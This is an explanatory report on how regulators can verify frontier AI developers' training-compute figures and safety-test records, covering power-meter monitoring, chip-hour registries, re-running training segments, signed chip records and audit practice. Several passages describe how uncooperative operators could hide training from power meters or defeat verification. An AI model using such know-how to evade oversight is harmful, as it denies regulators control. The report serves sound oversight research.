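A regulator can check a developer's compute figure for a large training run by repeating part of the computation or by comparing the figure with other companies' records. The companies that sold the chips, supplied the electricity and perhaps rented out the data centre each keep records. If a developer makes a false statement about a safety test, there may be no evidence of it outside the developer's own files.

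The right check depends on whether the developer made an honest mistake, knowingly gave a false figure, or never reported the training run.

| Check | What the regulator compares | Who has to cooperate | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two calculations | A figure based on the chips and one based on the model | The developer | Large mistakes |
| Cloud records | The reported total and the chips the developer rented | The cloud company | False figures, some undeclared runs |
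| Energy records | The reported chip-hours and the electricity used | The developer or the data centre | Large mistakes, some false figures |
| Chip-hour accounting | The hours the chips were available and the hours of declared work | The data centre | Undeclared runs |
| Partial re-running | The developer's saved results and the regulator's own | The developer | Mistakes and false figures in a declared run |
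| Signed usage records | The reported total and records that the chips produce | Chip makers and the developer | Potentially all three |

### Comparing two calculations

The easiest check compares the results of the two formulas described earlier, one based on the chips and the other on the model's size and training data. The European Commission can request both results and the numbers used to calculate them. Erben and colleagues accept that the results can differ by up to a factor of 2 without any dishonesty, but would treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 as evidence that the developer has broken the reporting rules.

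Those limits are generous. The following table shows the gap that some of the mistakes described earlier would produce, assuming the developer made no other errors:

| Mistake | Gap between the two figures |
|---|---|
| Using a chip's 8-bit speed for a 16-bit run | Factor of 2 |
| Entering 95 per cent chip activity instead of 40 per cent utilisation | Factor of 2.4 |
| Counting all 400 billion parameters when only 40 billion are active | Factor of 10 |
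| Counting the training text once when the model read it 164 times | Factor of 164 |
| Leaving fine-tuning and synthetic data out of both calculations | None |

An engineer who used the wrong chip speed would still be within the range that Erben and colleagues consider normal. The largest gap comes from a mistake anyone could make, so a gap above 10 is a good reason to ask questions but weak evidence of dishonesty. The last mistake, which the compliance officer made in the earlier example, would produce no gap because both calculations would omit the same work.

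Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this check can't detect fraud, because the developer supplies all the numbers. It also can't reveal an undeclared run. They suggest that the regulator also make its own estimates, for example from the model's benchmark scores. This requires no cooperation, but the results are rough. They propose it for spot checks on models clearly below the threshold.

### Cloud bills and electricity meters

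Many developers rent chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which record each customer's use for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers what these companies could do for regulators, including keeping records, checking customers' identities and accounting for their compute.

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 60 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. If each chip runs at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, the chips could perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The developer reports 1.1 × 10^25 for its model. The rental bill doesn't show whether the remaining chip-hours went to failed experiments, serving customers or training that nobody counted.

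Cloud records therefore give an upper limit on training compute. Erben and colleagues note that data on traffic between the chips would make this limit more precise, but it would still be an upper limit. The limit is most useful for small developers. A developer that rented only 2 million of these chip-hours and used no other chips could not have reached 10^25 FLOP, even if the chips ran at full speed.

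The records can also point to an undeclared run. If a customer rents tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network and keeps them for weeks, it is probably training a large model, and a regulator that received no report of the run could ask why. This requires cloud companies to know who their customers are, as banks must. A US executive order of 2023, since withdrawn, required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers training highly capable models. It also required companies to report any computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, about 100,000 modern AI chips.

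The regulator can also estimate chip-hours from electricity records. If a developer reports 8,000 megawatt-hours and each chip uses 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the total is about 6.7 million chip-hours. The result depends heavily on the power figure. For Google's TPU v3 chips, dividing by the rated power instead of the power they used in training would underestimate the hours by 31 to 46 per cent. The regulator would still have to assume a utilisation rate to convert chip-hours into compute. This method might reveal a threefold error in a report, but not a 10 per cent error.

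This check also depends on how the developer got the energy figure. EU law allows developers to report "known or estimated" energy consumption. If the developer calculated the figure from chip-hours, converting it back only reproduces the developer's own number. A reading from the data centre's meter avoids that problem.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

A regulator who wants to rule out undeclared training can start from the total time a data centre's chips were available. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a registry in which the data centre lists everything its chips did. Inspectors check the entries, subtract the confirmed hours from the total, and see whether enough time remains for a forbidden training run.

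For example, 20,000 chips running for 90 days provide 43.2 million chip-hours. At a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs at least:

10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 2.8 million chip-hours

If the inspectors can account for all but 2.8 million of the hours, or about 6.4 per cent, no undeclared run of that size could have taken place there. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 2.8 million hours is only 1.3 per cent of the total, so the check has to be more precise in the largest data centres, where developers are most likely to train large models.

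The accounting also has to cover every data centre that could contribute, because chips in different places can train the same model. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small sites. They were writing about agreements between rival countries, where a government might try to hide a training run. A regulator that mainly expects honest mistakes from companies could need less monitoring.

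To build such a registry, inspectors would first have to find and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could begin immediately with site visits and security cameras, if countries let them in. Confirming what the chips did is much harder, and most verification research concerns that step.

### Estimating compute from power use

One way to check what chips did is to measure the electricity they used while doing it. If E is the energy a machine used during a run, E₀ is the part that went on idling and other overheads, and r is the energy each operation takes, the number of operations is:

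C = (E − E₀) ÷ r

A researcher tested this idea on a machine with two Nvidia V100s, a chip several generations old. The researcher trained small language models in 88 configurations, varying the size and shape of the model and the length of the texts, and repeated each job ten times. Monitoring software recorded the chips' power draw, how busy their memory was and how much data passed between them. For comparison, a separate program calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices.

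The researcher used two-thirds of the configurations to calibrate the estimator and the rest to test it, and repeated this with 200 random splits. A simple linear formula that used all three signals had a median error of 15.1 per cent. The error was lower with power alone, at 12.9 per cent. A small neural network that used all three signals reduced it to 10.4 per cent.

The estimator's median error is well within the Commission's 30 per cent margin, but half the errors were larger than the median. An estimate this rough also couldn't reliably detect the compliance officer's 11 per cent omission. When the researcher tried to mislead the estimator, its median error rose to about 25 per cent.

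The experiment's main limitation is scale. It used two chips, while Llama 3.1 405B trained on 16,384. All the jobs came from the same program, used random text and one number format, and kept the chips at least 80 per cent busy. The estimator was also calibrated and tested on the same two chips. A real data centre runs many kinds of work at once, and chips fail or slow down. The experiment shows that the approach can work under good conditions, but its 10.4 per cent error is a poor guide to the error to expect on a large cluster.

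A more basic difficulty is that r isn't constant. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the voltage, the values the chip multiplies and where it stores them, so one meter reading is consistent with a range of totals. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100s to calculate how wide that range could be if the operator were uncooperative. With a power meter alone, they could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in its declared number format.

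Strong extra restrictions, including the right to re-run the declared work under observed conditions, reduced this to 5.9 per cent of capacity. That would be just low enough for the data centre with 20,000 chips, where inspectors could leave 6.4 per cent unexplained, but not for the one with 100,000. Even these results assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place.

### Telling training from other work

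A regulator looking for undeclared runs may need only a sign that training is going on, not an exact total. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in five-minute readings from a data centre's power meter. They detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator hadn't disguised, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

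A regulator who treated each reading separately would get about three false alarms a day at that rate. Other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm. All the readings were simulated because the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current drawn by only one Nvidia H200. He recorded it during the declared activities, which were idling and running a trained model, and had software flag anything that looked different. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second stretches of training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

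The software's accuracy depends on the recording it starts from. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of later idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But if the recording is corrupt, the software can miss training without giving any warning.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a way to recognise training from nine standard readings, such as temperature and memory use, which Nvidia chips can provide once a second without slowing down. The readings don't expose the developer's code, data or model. Detailed profiling software would show more, but it makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long. But the chips' readings come from equipment the operator controls, whereas an inspector can install and lock a separate power meter.

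### Re-running part of the training

A regulator can repeat some of a developer's training and see whether it gets the same result. This checks whether the developer trained its model in the way it described, which power readings can't establish. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that developers keep a transcript of each large run, including the data, the settings and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training).

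*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking researchers' training runs, sets out one way to do this:

1. The developer divides the run into short segments. For each, it saves the model's weights (its parameter values) at the start and end and a list of the data used in between. It also saves the optimiser state, the running averages that help determine the next update.
2. It publishes a hash of these files, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them.
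3. The verifier then picks some segments at random, so the developer can't know in advance which ones it will check.
4. For each of these, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint and trains on the same data for the same number of steps.
5. It measures how far its result is from the saved one, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

The last step allows for small differences because an honest re-run may not match exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) traces much of this mismatch to how chips round numbers and the order in which they add them. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Over a long run, such differences can add up to noticeably different weights. Engineers can force chips to give repeatable results, but this often makes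 the chips considerably slower.

A verifier can save compute by re-running only a random sample of the training segments. If a tenth of 1,000 segments are false, a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false segment. If only 1 per cent are false, the chance is 26 per cent. For the invented model's main run of 0.98 × 10^25 FLOP, re-running 30 segments would take about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than the EU's lower threshold for a general-purpose model.

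Storing checkpoints is also a burden. At 12 bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 4.8 terabytes, and a thousand take up 4.8 petabytes. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by having the verifier make its selection at regular intervals, so the developer can delete the rest each time.

If re-running the training from one checkpoint reproduces the next, this shows that the stated data and settings lead from one to the other. If this holds throughout the run, the regulator can trust the stated parameter and token counts and calculate compute from them without guessing utilisation. Re-running could therefore detect much smaller errors than the other checks available to outsiders.

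But a match in a few segments doesn't prove that the whole transcript is genuine. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds more tests. In one, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Another helps show whether particular data was part of the training, because models temporarily do better on text they have just seen. In the paper's experiments, the tests caught every attack known from earlier research on this kind of proof.

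Even a perfect transcript covers only one declared run. It doesn't include synthetic data that another team generated or a separate model that the developer never mentioned. Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save part of whatever model is in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for a transcript that matches each saved fragment. A fragment with no matching transcript would suggest an undeclared run.

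### Chips that sign their own records

Shavit's plan needs chips whose records an inspector can trust. A chip could hold a secret key and use it to sign each record of its activity. Anyone could then check that the record came from that chip and that nobody had altered it. The regulator would add up the signed records and compare the total with the developer's report.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its key. The monitoring processors on many chips could combine their records into one statement, such as that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or how the developer trained the model.

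In principle, signed records could leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But someone would still have to decide which jobs count as training under the regulator's rule, and a signature wouldn't correct a job that was labeled wrongly.

Developers can't yet provide such records. Nvidia sells chips with "confidential computing", which encrypts data while the chip works on it and can verify some of the software that is running. Petrie and colleagues reported in April 2025 that this didn't yet work for jobs spread over several chips, although Nvidia had indicated that its next generation would support such jobs. They were confident that some version of their design was feasible but listed several unsolved technical problems. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the tamper-resistant connections and trusted monitoring firmware needed for this kind of verification "do not yet exist".

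Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. If work had started at once with enough money, the engineers would have had about that long by 2026.

### Confidentiality, cost and private data centres

The developer's main objection is likely to be that verification exposes trade secrets. Partial re-running is the most intrusive method, because the verifier needs the model's weights and training data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that companies may, for commercial reasons, not want to hand these over.

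Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest running the check in a "trusted cluster". The verifier would supply and run the computers, while the developer would control the building and everything that leaves it, so that only the result gets out. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". It probably is between hostile governments, but it may be easier for a company and its domestic regulator, since regulators already handle confidential business records. For less sensitive checks, Erben and colleagues favour figures based on chip use, because these figures reveal less than the model's design or dataset size.

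Comparing two calculations or looking at a cloud bill costs very little, but cost is a serious objection to the methods that need new equipment. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. Attaching a sensor to every AI chip would mean making and installing millions of devices, but they say that one sensor per server rack would be far cheaper if regulators can accept larger errors, and that only operators with thousands of chips need monitoring. Their paper draws on 18 expert interviews rather than trials, and they say that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested.

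Cloud records are less useful when the developer owns its data centres or belongs to the same company as its cloud provider, because the records no longer come from an independent source. EU regulators also have limited power to demand records from data centres outside Europe, where about 75 per cent of them are located. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary arrangement in which developers ask their cloud providers for usage data and submit it as proof. This could help an honest developer, but it wouldn't work for one that refuses or has no outside provider.

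For companies with their own data centres, if chip makers had to disclose large sales, the regulator would know roughly how many chips each company owns. It could then estimate an upper bound on the company's compute, much as it would from a cloud bill. The regulator could also install its own power meters, though these can't yet measure training compute accurately at the scale of a data centre.

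Baker and colleagues also recommend interviews and whistleblower protection, which need no new technology and apply to any company, whether or not it owns its chips. EU whistleblower protection already covers breaches of the AI Act. These methods depend on what employees remember and are willing to say, so they are poorly suited to checking whether a total is 0.98 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But an engineer may well remember a training run that is missing from the company's report.

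## Record-keeping duties and audits

An engineer who remembers an unreported training run can tell a regulator where to look, but the regulator will want documents before acting on her account. Financial auditors follow written rules on how far to trust each kind of evidence, because they check accounts that a company has prepared about itself, largely from its own records.

### How auditors rank evidence

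Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Many other countries use International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 500 or a national edition of it, such as FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), from Britain's Financial Reporting Council. Both rank evidence in roughly this way:

- Evidence from an independent, well-informed source outside the company is better than evidence from inside it.
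- Evidence that auditors obtain themselves is better than evidence they get indirectly.
- Original documents are better than copies or scans.
- The company's own records are better when its controls over them work. A control is a routine that prevents or catches errors, such as a limit on who can edit a log.

ISA 500 also treats documents as more reliable than oral answers. Its example is that notes written at the time of a meeting are more reliable than someone's later account of it. The American standard has no such general rule. Neither standard quantifies the difference, so they can't show how much accuracy an auditor loses by relying on memory.

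The ranking has exceptions, and FRC warns that an independent source may be unreliable if it doesn't know the facts. For example, a cloud company's invoice comes from outside the developer, but the company may not know which chip-hours went into which model.

Under both standards, asking staff is not enough. FRC explains that an answer may reveal an error, but that questions alone ordinarily can't show that there isn't one. An engineer who says her team forgot to count the fine-tuning has revealed an error, but one who says the compute figure is complete may not know about the data team's cluster. Asking more people doesn't necessarily help, because ten colleagues who heard the same wrong figure in a meeting will all repeat it.

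### Testing a company's own records

When auditors use a log or spreadsheet that the company produced, they have to check that it is accurate, complete and detailed enough for the purpose. PCAOB lets them test either the data itself or the controls over it. For the compliance officer's compute figure in the earlier example, an auditor could:

1. repeat the multiplication;
2. run the search of the scheduler's database herself instead of accepting the engineer's total;
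3. find out who can change or delete entries in the log, and whether anyone checks how staff label their jobs;
4. compare the chip-hours with a cloud bill or an electricity meter.

If the developer passes on the cloud bill as a file, the auditor also has to consider whether someone changed it. The PCAOB requires auditors to learn how the company received and stored such files, and to test either the files for changes or the controls that should prevent changes.

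The first two checks would not reveal that the compliance officer had left out the second cluster, because her arithmetic and the main log were correct. To find an omission, an auditor has to start somewhere other than the report. The FRC gives the example of a company that may have understated what it owes its suppliers. Checking the bills the company recorded would not reveal this, so the auditor should look at later payments, suppliers' statements and delivery records that match no bill.

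For safety tests, an auditor could start from contractors' invoices, the accounts the developer opened for outside experts, and the jobs that ran the model before release, then look for the corresponding tests in the system card.

How an auditor picks the items to check limits what she can conclude. Suppose she checks the five claims in a system card that look most doubtful and finds that one is wrong. Under the PCAOB standard, she can't infer that a fifth of all the card's claims are wrong, because she didn't choose the five to represent the rest.

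Auditors don't always do this work properly. American inspectors who reviewed audits in 2021 and 2022 found that 17 per cent of the deficiencies they identified involved too little testing of company data or of the controls over it. The details of the rules may also change, because the board that writes the international standards has proposed a revision of ISA 500 and is taking comments until 15 December (IAASB, 2026).

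### What workplace injury logs leave out

American employers have kept records about their own safety for decades. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many of them to log work-related injuries and illnesses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys about 230,000 workplaces a year and asks for details of every case in which someone missed at least a day of work. Researchers can check the answers against hospital files and records from workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injured workers' medical costs and lost wages.

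In Washington State, the survey captured only about 70 per cent of the compensation claims that belonged in it between 2002 and 2011. Gunter (2016), in *An update on SOII undercount research activities*, says that the largest workplaces reported most completely, and that employers were more likely to report fractures than sprains. *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness* (Marcum, Chin and colleagues, 2017) cites other studies in which the survey missed 20 to 70 per cent of cases.

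Washington researchers asked 103 employers about 171 claims that were missing from the 2012 survey. In 60 cases, the employer had not made a mistake. Either the injury qualified for compensation but didn't belong in the survey, or the claim was in the survey but hard to match. In 25 cases, the employer had answered the survey incorrectly, and in 78, the employer's log was wrong. The researchers chose these claims to learn why claims go missing, so the counts don't show how common each reason is overall. Still, about three-quarters of the employers' mistakes in this sample were in the log, and an inspector who only compared the survey forms with the logs would have missed most of them.

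Wuellner and Bonauto (2014), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Employer Recordkeeping and Underreporting in the BLS Survey*, looked at how people keep the logs. They analysed interviews with record keepers at 110 workplaces in Washington, of which 13 had no log at all. Only 11 followed all four of the rules that the researchers asked about:

- using OSHA's definition of a case;
- recording it within seven days;
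- classifying its severity correctly;
- including the temporary workers they supervise.

At 44 workplaces, staff entered cases later than the rules allow, for example at the end of the year or when the insurance paperwork arrived. A log filled in from memory in December looks like a record made at the time, but it has the same errors as a report based on recall. An auditor of an AI developer would therefore need to know when staff wrote a document as well as what it contains. Software usually stores that date, though copying or editing a file can change it.

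Breaking any one of the four rules made no clear difference to whether a workplace had left claims out of the survey. This is surprising, but almost every workplace broke at least one rule, and the sample was small. Workplaces that logged every injury that led to a medical visit, which is more than OSHA requires, seem to have reported more completely. They made up 24 per cent of the workplaces with no missing claims and 5 per cent of those with missing claims.

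### Who benefits from a short log

Wuellner and Bonauto also asked whether companies used injury figures to evaluate supervisors or record keepers. Of the 42 workplaces with missing claims, 33 per cent did, compared with 13 per cent of the 68 with none missing. A supervisor whose appraisal depends on a low injury count has a reason to decide that a borderline case doesn't belong in the log.

Another possible explanation is that workplaces with more claims had more chances to be counted as under-reporters, since missing even one claim was enough. If an employer has a 10 per cent chance of missing each claim, it will miss at least one of ten about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^10). Large, busy workplaces may have more claims and be more likely to judge supervisors by their numbers.

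Other evidence suggests that people's interests affect what goes in the log. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed health practitioners who treat injured workers. According to Reliable Plant, a trade publication, more than a third had faced pressure from employers or workers to give too little treatment, so that the injury would not have to be recorded. If a practitioner gave in, the log could omit the injury and still be accurate under the rules.

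A study in Michigan used hospital records to check a different duty, under which employers must tell OSHA within 24 hours when an injured worker goes into hospital. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2022), in *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, matched the two sets of reports for 2016 to 2018:

| | Hospital reported the worker | Hospital did not |
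|---|---|---|
| Employer reported the worker | 611 | 649 |
| Employer did not | 1,627 | Unknown |

They put employers' compliance at 43.6 per cent, because employers had reported 1,260 of the 2,887 known workers. That may be generous, since the total leaves out everyone whom neither side reported. Of the 2,238 workers in the hospital reports, employers had reported only 611, or 27 per cent. If hospitals were equally likely to report a worker whether or not the employer had, the true total would be:

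1,260 × 2,238 ÷ 611 ≈ 4,600 workers

On that assumption, employers reported about 27 per cent of all cases. If the researchers missed any matches, this estimate is too low. Employers also sent 257 reports that the rule didn't require, about a sixth of the total.

The files that researchers use to check employers are also incomplete, like the tax returns in the household studies. *Analyzing Workers’ Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a comparison in six states where the BLS survey missed almost 340,000 injuries that caused lost work time. The workers’ compensation systems missed more than 180,000, and about 69,000 were in neither source.

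These findings apply better to AI safety tests and incidents than to compute. A scheduler logs jobs automatically, but someone has to decide whether an injury belongs in the log. Someone also has to decide whether an expert's afternoon with a model was a "test", or whether an agent's odd behaviour was an "incident". AI developers are large companies with technical staff, and larger employers did better in both Washington and Michigan. But an injured worker may also appear in hospital or insurance records, while an omitted safety test usually leaves no record outside the company.

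### What AI laws require

AI laws can impose three easily confused kinds of duty on developers: to publish information, to keep it or give it to officials, and to let an outsider audit it.

In Europe, the public sees relatively little of developers' documentation. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data, and tell companies that build products on a model about its abilities and limits. Developers give the AI Office the fuller technical documentation, including the compute figure, when it asks. Developers of models with systemic risk must also document and report serious incidents. Releasing a model under an open licence can remove some documentation duties, but not for models with systemic risk.

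California's SB 53 relies more on publication. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In Illinois, large developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year, and publish a report before releasing a new or substantially changed model.

In Illinois, some information goes only to officials. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) lists regular summaries, sent to the state's emergency management agency, of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines depend on somebody noticing the incident, and OpenAI took about a week to connect the July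 attack on Hugging Face with its own agents.

Record-keeping duties are narrower than they may sound. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice agree to keep their model documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. This covers the completed form but not the scheduler logs behind it. A compute figure could therefore stay on file until 2036, long after the developer had deleted the data needed to check it. California lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years. That text is the developer's account of a test and may not match what happened.

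FRC tells auditors to expect that a company may not keep electronic data long enough for the audit and, if necessary, to ask it to keep some of the data for longer. For an AI developer, the most useful records to keep would be the job log, the utilisation figures, the test transcripts and the settings. An annual auditor could ask for these, but would have to do so before the developer deletes them.

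### The Commission's first requests

The European Commission's AI Office sent developers its first requests for information in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The 24th seems more likely, since the 29th was a Saturday.

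The Commission sent two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations, and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to developers that had not published summaries of their training data, and also covered copyright. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the Commission asked for training compute figures.

The accounts also disagree about how many companies received each set of requests. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests and gives no number for the safety ones. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives more than 30 for both sets together. Arab 48 says the Commission is reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies. Far fewer than 30 developers may have had to answer questions about safety.

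A request must state what information the Commission wants, why, and by when. It must also warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The fines for incomplete answers give developers a reason to search their files, because they can't know what they have forgotten if they answer from memory. If the answers aren't good enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what developers tell it.

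A request doesn't establish that a company broke the rules. In October, the Commission was still reviewing the replies, so it is too early to judge how accurate they were.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the duty applies to developers of the largest models if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the audit requirement with earlier laws, which rely on documents that developers write themselves.

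The compute threshold is 10^26 operations, as in California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar rule on what counts. The developer calculates its own total first. If it wrongly calculates 9 × 10^25 for its largest model, the audit duty doesn't apply, so no auditor checks the figure. An audit can correct other statements by a developer that puts itself above the threshold, but somebody else has to check developers that put themselves just below it.

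These compliance audits test whether a company did what the law and its own published framework require, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year. Anthropic did a check of this kind on itself and found that safety tests were three days late.

The value of an audit also depends on how deeply the auditor looks. A full financial audit aims at "reasonable assurance", which means enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong opinion acceptably low. Accountants also offer a cheaper review that relies mainly on questions and plausibility checks and gives only "limited assurance". Applied to an AI developer, each further step would catch different mistakes:

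| What the auditor does | A compute figure that omits a second cluster | A safety test missing from the system card |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the person who wrote the report | Misses it if she believes the figure is complete | Misses it if she never heard of the test |
| Compares the report with the files cited in it | Misses it, because the main log matches | Misses it |
| Starts from all jobs and invoices and looks for them in the report | Finds it | Finds a contractor's test but may miss an informal one |
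| Gets evidence from outside the company | Finds it if the developer rented the chips | Finds it only if an outsider took part |

An auditor who stopped after the second step could truthfully write that the report agreed with the developer's records, but readers would probably take that to mean more than it does.

### Objections to audits

The third step in the table is the most expensive part of an audit because someone has to sort through thousands of jobs. Illinois partly addresses this cost by exempting smaller companies. For the companies it covers, the fines may be too low to make a thorough audit worthwhile. Latham & Watkins put the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million.

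Developers also worry about revealing secrets. To check a claim about bioweapons tests, an auditor may have to read transcripts that contain dangerous instructions and details of how the model works. The developer can limit the risk by having the auditor read them on site and take nothing away. Financial auditors already handle confidential records. But secrecy can weaken the audit. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider how restrictions on evidence affect its reliability, and an AI auditor who sees only selected transcripts should do the same. METR's reviews show that an evaluator may see a lot and still need the company's approval before making it public.

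Illinois requires the developer to hire the auditor, which could make the auditor less independent, since a firm that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, and regulators inspect those audit firms to guard against lenient audits.

A further objection is that people write records to satisfy whoever checks them, and the injury logs are the best evidence for this. If developers expect an auditor to read every test file, staff may hold awkward discussions by phone, call a worrying test an experiment, or write up only the tests that went well. The files would then look better but contain less information. A regulator that had previously received candid but untidy documents could end up worse off.

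This is a good argument against judging staff by the number of problems in their records, but a weaker one against audits. Developers can have their test software save every transcript automatically, with the date, settings and model version, so nobody has to decide whether to write a test down. Auditors can then look for gaps, such as a model version that staff used heavily before release but that appears in no test file. But automatic records can't include a test that a manager skipped to avoid having to disclose the result.
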